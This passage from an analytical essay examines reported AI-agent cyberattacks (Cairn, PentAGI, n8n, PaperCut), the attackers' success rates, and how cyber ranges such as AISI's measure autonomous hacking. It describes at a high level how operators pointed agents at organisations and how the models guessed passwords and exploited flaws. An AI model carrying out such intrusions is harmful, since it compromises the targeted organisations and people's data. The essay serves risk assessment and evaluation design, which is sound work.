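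Earlier claims of this kind also met scepticism. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes the doubts that followed. The percentage depends on how one counts the work. If every request to a server counts as a unit, the AI will have done nearly everything, even if a person chose all 30 targets.

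Google also confirmed that attackers have used the open-source attack frameworks PentAGI and Cairn against live targets. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, one attacker probed many Asian organisations with a modified PentAGI between August and early October. Google thinks these frameworks currently give up stealth for speed, as the agents on the cyber ranges often did.

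### Nineteen organisations chosen by name

The Cairn attacks are the best evidence on agents used against chosen organisations. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Unit 42's findings that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained unauthorised access or took data at 10 of them. The targets included chip-industry suppliers, defence-policy bodies and human rights groups. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China.

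The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Cairn then has a model review the information it has, choose one action, carry it out and record the result. This repeats until the model decides it has reached the goal or run out of options, or the operator stops it. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Thirteen used GLM 5.2, which AISI has also tested. The others used two DeepSeek models, and the attackers switched to the stronger one to retry organisations that the weaker one had failed to break into.

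Ten successes against 19 named targets is a very high rate, but Unit 42 defines success broadly. At a defence-policy programme, an open registration page exposed about 500 user records, which may not have given the attackers a foothold. More seriously, password guessing produced dozens of working logins at an industry standards body, and one guessed password at a semiconductor company led to new administrator accounts.

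People had done some of the preparation. One task against a supplier of chip-making equipment included the addresses of its VPN gateways and the names and shared passwords of its VPN groups. The attackers had also added a package of exploitation instructions that the public version of Cairn lacks. An industry body or a chip company also probably has far more systems on the internet than the engineering firm, which had a website and one gateway.

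Many of the weaknesses were in how each organisation had set up its websites, accounts and cloud storage. At a US teachers' union, for instance, a fault in account creation gave access to more than a million member records. Version scans do not detect such faults, so published counts of vulnerable appliances would have been a poor guide to which of the 19 would be breached.

The table compares attempts with successes. It leaves out exploit_agent because Google published no number of victims.

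| Case | How the attacker found targets | Tried | Succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate | Scanning for management pages | Not published | Over 600 devices | AWS |
| Langflow, agent alone | FOFA | 84 servers | 0 | Unit 42 |
| n8n, agent alone | FOFA | About 100 of 25,209 listed | 0 | Unit 42 |
| The same operator, all attacks | FOFA | Over 460, plus an unknown number | 14 | Unit 42 |
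| PaperCut | Netlas and lists of unknown origin | 517 in the first full run, more later | 440 servers | GreyNoise, Blackpoint Cyber |
| Cairn | Chosen by name | At least 19 organisations | 10 organisations | Help Net Security |

Most of the difference between PaperCut and n8n comes from the flaws. The PaperCut flaws needed no login and, judging by the results, no unusual setting, so a large share of unpatched servers were exploitable. The n8n flaw needed a public upload form, which few owners seem to have had. Cairn's operators had an agent spend up to two days on each organisation and could use any weakness they found, rather than relying on a single flaw.

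### Zero-days and other exploited flaws

Google also counts flaws attackers are known to have exploited. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026) gives the yearly zero-day totals, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the figures for all exploited flaws and for 2026.

| Period | Zero-days | All exploited flaws |
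|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | – |
| 2024 | 78 | – |
| 2025 | 90 | 127 |
| January to August 2026 | About 88 (11 a month) | 141 |

The monthly average for all exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so known flaws account for 4.5 of the 7.5 increase, or 60%. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public exploits into working attacks more quickly, but this cannot be tested with these totals because they do not record which attackers used AI.

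The rise in zero-days is weaker than it looks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the figure for August alone as 22. Without that month, the average for 2026 is

(88 − 22) ÷ 7 ≈ 9.4 a month,

only slightly above 2025. Google itself warns, in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), that a few campaigns or a vendor's release schedule can easily move such small monthly numbers. The number of published flaws also doubled between January and August, to 10,740 a month, and attackers exploited only 0.23% of those published in 2026.

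ITPro also quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who sees two explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Either AI models are much better at exploiting known flaws than at finding important new ones, or attackers are finding new ones and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely because so many security researchers are using AI to look for zero-days.

These totals count flaws, not break-ins. PaperCut's two flaws add two to the August figure whether attackers used them on one server or 440. The totals also show that a four-day delay before the first attack is fairly ordinary. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more groups did so within seven.

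### How these cases came to light

Most of the detailed accounts exist because an attacker was careless. AWS found the FortiGate attacker's plans and victim data on a server that anyone could read. The PaperCut attacker and the operator of exploit_agent also left servers open. In the Unit 42 case, the agent was asked over Telegram to start a file server and started one in the operator's home folder, which exposed access keys, target lists and the agent's own logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the attackers were giving their models. In September Unit 42 published another report, on attackers in Latin America, that also depended on basic security errors.

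Careful attackers are therefore probably missing from the record. They may be more skilled, and if so, the published failures understate what AI agents can do when used well. But careless attackers can also succeed, as they did against the 395 PaperCut victims.

Without the attacker's files, an investigator may not be able to tell that AI was involved. An agent trying a common password on a firewall looks much the same from the firewall's side as a script doing so. GreyNoise had been tracking the PaperCut attacker's address since early July for attacks on products from Citrix, SonicWall and others. AWS recognised some of the FortiGate tools as AI-written partly by their style, such as comments that only repeated the name of the function below them, which an attacker could easily remove.

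Security companies also see different parts of the problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by its subsidiary Mandiant, activity involving Google's Gemini models and its own research. Organisations usually call in investigators after an attack has worked, so Mandiant's cases lean towards successes. CyberScoop reported another Unit 42 investigation, at one of Unit 42's own customers, in which an attacker's agents exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. An AI company can see attacks made with its own models, but most of the agents described here ran on models from DeepSeek or Zhipu, the maker of GLM. OpenAI found and disabled an account that it linked to the operator in the July case, but that operator had used DeepSeek for most of the autonomous work.

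The companies publishing these accounts also sell protection against such attacks, and several promote their own products in the reports. They therefore have a reason to prefer dramatic cases, though Unit 42 did publish a campaign in which the agent failed to break into anything. Such failures rarely become public unless a security company publishes them, because the targets have no break-in to report. Most owners of the 84 Langflow servers probably do not know that an agent tried to get in.

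## From exposure counts to the chance of entry

The agent that Unit 42 found searching for n8n servers stopped after about 100 addresses. Estimating whether it would have broken in somewhere if it had continued requires a different calculation from estimating whether it could have broken into one particular company.

### An attacker who will take any victim

If any victim will do, the attacker's expected number of break-ins is

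hosts listed × share live × share vulnerable × share exploitable × success rate of the attempt.

Each share applies to the hosts left by the one before, so the share vulnerable means the share of live hosts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation to estimate the damage from AI-assisted crime. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the harm per success. With a scan count, the calculation can start from the number of targets instead of the number of attackers.

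The last factor needs a strict definition of success, such as the one in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026). That paper counts initial access only when the attacker can demonstrate something like an interactive shell, a remote login or the ability to run commands. A connection or a banner does not count.

The n8n case has a rough figure for every factor.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
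|---|---|---|
| Listed in China | 25,209 | FOFA |
| Live and not a duplicate | 13% | The Censys staff's 2024 tests of FOFA, all products |
| Vulnerable | 26% | Shadowserver, early 2026 |
| Exploitable | 0.11% | A Shodan search by Horizon3.ai |
| Attempt succeeds | 100% | Assumed |

The 26% comes from figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Shadowserver first counted more than 105,000 vulnerable n8n servers out of over 230,000, and its count later fell to about 59,500. Censys searched for versions older than the fix and found 26,512 hosts at the time. That is about a quarter of Shadowserver's first count, so the total is much less certain than the table suggests.

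The 0.11% is the weakest figure. In *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), Noah King of the security company Horizon3.ai explains that an attacker needs a form open to the public and a way to see the file that the flaw exposes, such as a chatbot on the same server that can read files. King found more than 70,000 n8n servers on Shodan, and 76 of them had the chatbot component. The true share could be higher because there are other ways to get the file out, or lower because some of the 76 may have been patched or had no public form. Horizon3.ai sells tests that show which flaws are exploitable, so it benefits when alarming counts turn out to overstate the risk. It also reports that none of its customers had an exploitable n8n server, even among those running vulnerable versions.

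Multiplying the factors gives

25,209 × 0.13 × 0.26 × 0.0011 × 1 ≈ 0.9.

An agent that tried every Chinese server on the list could therefore expect to get into about one. At the same rates, FOFA's worldwide list of 647,017 would yield about 24 break-ins. If the n8n flaw had been as easy to use as PaperCut's, which worked on roughly 44% of the live servers in the attacker's first full run, the Chinese list alone would have yielded about 1,400. Both estimates for the Chinese list start from the same exposure count, so that count alone is a poor guide to how many break-ins to expect.

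The agent's results provide a check on the middle of the estimate. If 20% of FOFA's records are live and 26% of live servers are vulnerable, about 5% of listed addresses, or two in every 40, should lead to a vulnerable server. The agent probed roughly 40 addresses and found three vulnerable servers.

The formula assumes that the attacker tries every host, but the agent did not. A short script could have checked the whole list without consulting the model about each address, and the expected yield would then have depended very little on the model's skill. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make a related point about their own model of cybercrime, which treats extra AI-enabled attacks as a fraction of today's total. They note that one person running attacks at machine speed might launch orders of magnitude more than that.

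### What forty failures rule out

The agent's own failures give a separate estimate, which needs no figures from Shodan or Shadowserver. Suppose a fraction *q* of the listed addresses would let the agent in, and it picked its 40 at random. The chance that all 40 fail is (1 − *q*)⁴⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *q* that the failures do not rule out at the usual 95% level:

(1 − *q*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 7.2%.

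A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of failures, gives 3/40 = 7.5%. (The 3 comes from the logarithm of 20 and has nothing to do with the three vulnerable servers.) Across the Chinese list, that still allows

25,209 × 0.075 ≈ 1,900 entries.

If a third of the records are duplicates, the limit is about 1,200 distinct servers. The earlier figure of about 750 came from counting all 100 sampled addresses as failures, but the agent tested the last 50 or so less thoroughly, looking only for public forms.

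These limits hold only if the sample was random, and Unit 42 does not say how the agent chose its addresses. It may have taken the first results that FOFA returned, which could have been the most recently scanned servers or a group of servers at one hosting company. If that company had set up all 40 from the same template, they would be closer to one independent trial than to 40.

The agent may also have missed a way in. King notes that owners can put forms at addresses they choose, where a quick scan would not find them. He also writes that any public form is enough, while Unit 42 says the exploit needed one that accepts file uploads. An agent following the exploit's instructions could have ruled out a server that a more careful attacker would have entered. The 1,900 is therefore at best a limit on what that agent would have achieved with that exploit.

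The record is consistent with both an expected yield of one and an upper limit of 1,900. The true number is probably much closer to one, because King's account explains why the necessary settings are rare, but 76 servers on Shodan are too few to estimate it precisely.

### An attacker with one named target

An attacker who wants one particular organisation cannot make up for a low success rate by trying more victims. Suppose the organisation has *k* exposed services and each is usable with probability *p*. If the services are independent, the chance that none is usable is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one way in is

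1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Nobody has measured *p* for a typical organisation. If it were 1%, an invented value, the attacker's chance of getting in would be 18% with 20 exposed services and 87% with 200. For the engineering firm, which exposes a website and a gateway, it would be 2%.

Real services are rarely independent. A company with 200 services may run ten copies of each of 20 standard installations. If one copy has a usable flaw, the other nine have it too, so the attacker has 20 chances instead of 200. Organisations also differ in how well they look after their systems. Suppose half of them have no usable services, and each service in the other half has a 2% chance of being usable. The average is still 1%, but the careful half can add any number of services without becoming easier to enter.

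| Exposed services | All independent | Identical in groups of ten | Half of organisations have none usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 17% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 49% |

(All of these figures use the invented 1% average. In the first row, the two services count as one group.)

The 87% is therefore the most fragile number in the table. An attacker who will take any victim doesn't have this problem, because the expected number of break-ins is the same whether or not the services are independent. If 1,000 services are each usable with probability 1%, the attacker expects ten break-ins even if all the services share a configuration. Sharing only makes it more likely that the attacker gets many break-ins or none.

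The formula also describes a single day. When a vendor announces a flaw in the engineering firm's gateway, *p* for that gateway may jump from almost nothing to near certainty until the administrator installs the fix. An attacker ready to act during that time has a much better chance than one who tries once on an ordinary day.

Exposed services are only some of the routes in. Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to phishing and software flaws:

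1 − (1 − *p*(phishing)) × (1 − *p*(flaw)).

If phishing the engineering firm works 10% of the time (also an invented figure), the attacker's chance of getting in rises from 2% to about 12%. Most of that 12% comes from phishing, which no scan would detect. The Cairn operators succeeded against their named targets far more often than either figure, but most of those targets probably had much more online.

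### From entry to control of the network

A range result can supply the next step. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company in six of ten runs, starting from inside. For the organisation with 20 independent services, the chance of a complete attack would be

0.18 × 0.60 ≈ 11%.

Multiplying the 18% by the 60% is correct if 60% is the chance of takeover for an attacker who has just entered this organisation. But the 60% comes from six successes in ten runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of 26% to 88%. Even if the 18% were certain, the product could be anywhere from 5% to 16%.

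The range may also be a poor match for the target. It has no defenders, and a company that watches its network would probably bring the 60% down. AISI's agent also starts on the company's network, where it can reach other machines. An attacker who enters through an n8n server that the company rents from a cloud provider may find no office network behind it, only the passwords stored on the server. Those might open other systems, but getting further would be a different task from the one AISI tested.

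The PaperCut attacker became domain administrator at about 3% of the organisations it entered. This is not a fair test of the 60%, but it shows how far an attacker's results can fall below a range score when nobody is trying to take over every network.

Poor maintenance has the opposite effect. An organisation that leaves an exploitable server online probably has weak passwords inside as well, so the organisations attackers enter are easier to take over than average. A range modelled on an average company would then underestimate the chance of taking them over. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects this kind of link between stages.

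### Whether testers should grant the foothold

Security testers have long started their exercises inside the network, an approach they call assumed breach. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) give the usual reason: an attacker "will eventually reach the local network", so testers save effort by studying what happens next. Their agent attacked a simulated Windows network from a Linux machine already connected to it. Their 2026 companion paper states the premise more bluntly: "Attackers will gain access to internal organization networks." The agent in *Cochise* (2026) also starts with control of a machine inside the target network, and the paper states that it does not address initial access.

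Few researchers argue outright that giving the attacker a foothold exaggerates the threat. Evaluators mostly raise the concern as a limit on their own results. AISI confines its conclusion about Mythos Preview to networks that the attacker has already entered. Anterola and colleagues warn that their formula for initial access does not apply directly to scores from AISI's range, because every run there uses the same way in.

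For the engineering firm, that limit matters enormously. Someone who read the 60% as the chance that an agent could take over the firm would be wrong by a factor of 50, since a 2% chance of entry makes it

0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2%.

A test that grants the foothold loses much less realism when the attacker will take any victim. Such an attacker will have footholds in hundreds of organisations after a flaw like PaperCut's. How many of those organisations they can exploit further depends on the skills that a range measures, provided the range resembles those organisations.

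An attacker can also buy access instead of breaking in. One of Anterola and colleagues' attack scenarios is a data breach that begins with purchased credentials. An attacker who buys a working VPN password for the engineering firm starts in roughly the same position as AISI's agent, or a better one, since AISI gives its agent no credentials. But someone has to be selling access to that particular firm, so buying is easier for a criminal who will accept any company.

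Happe and Cito's "eventually" does a lot of the work. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of someone breaking in, another invented figure. Over ten years the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A defender arranging the internal network should plan for a breach, but assuming one is a bad way to estimate what one agent will achieve against one company this month.

Tests that start the agent inside the network also leave out a stage where AI may matter a good deal. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI helps attackers more with initial access, execution and impact than with the other 11 stages in their list. They drew the estimates from cybersecurity experts and from language models imitating experts, and they advise against relying on the exact numbers. Anterola and colleagues point out that agents on AISI's range mostly got stuck later, while moving between machines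 and getting data out. But those agents started inside the network, so their results are not evidence that getting in is easy.

### What a range starting outside would need

A better test would give the agent a simulated scan engine to search, along with either a company's name or permission to attack any of several simulated companies. The engine's records should contain the same kinds of errors as a real engine's. If it imitated FOFA, four in five records would point to no live service and a third would be duplicates. Some addresses should belong to other simulated organisations, so testers can see whether the agent attacks the wrong target.

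In a test range meant to resemble the internet, most machines that look vulnerable should be safe. The test machines that Huang and colleagues built could serve as a model. Some were vulnerable, some were patched or protected by their settings, and some ran unaffected software. Most of their machines on an affected version were open to attack, but a realistic range might have 20 patched machines with old version banners for every exploitable one, to match how often Shodan's version-based tags proved wrong.

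A test range should include decoys, as the networks that Liu and colleagues built do. Agents can sometimes discard a dead end, as GPT-5.5 did with an empty data store at the edge of one network before it found the vulnerable application. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* goes further and tests an agent that is not told which hosts are fake. After gaining a foothold, the agent can run a check and abandon the host if it seems to be a decoy. The agent uses o3-mini, which is well behind current models, but the same check would suit a larger range.

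Some companies in the range should have no way in. This is the biggest difference from existing ranges, and it changes how testers should score the agent. Suppose five of 100 simulated companies have a way in. One agent spends 500 steps on every company, for a total of 50,000. Another spends 50 steps on each and then 500 more on each of the ten most promising, for a total of 10,000. If both get into four companies, a score based only on successful entries would rate them equally, even though the second agent used a fifth of the steps.

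A test range should offer ways in other than software flaws. Liu and colleagues leave out phishing and supply-chain attacks, so even a perfect score on their tasks would cover only part of a real company's attack surface. A range could include simulated employees, as Irregular's scenarios do, and a market where the agent can buy a password.

When an agent fails to get in, the testers could record the failure and then give the agent a foothold in the same company. They would then learn about the later stages from every run, which answers the practical objection to starting outside. They could also compare takeover rates between the companies the agent entered by itself and those it did not, to see whether companies that are easy to enter are also easy to take over.

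Such a range would need many companies, because measuring a low rate takes many trials. By the rule used for the n8n servers, showing that an agent gets into fewer than 1% of companies takes about 300 failures in a row. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 costs $85, so 300 attempts would cost $25,500, or less if the agent gives up early. AISI plans to build ranges with active defenders and to track how AI-driven attack tests perform on real systems. The tests on real systems could eventually replace the invented 1% with a measured value.
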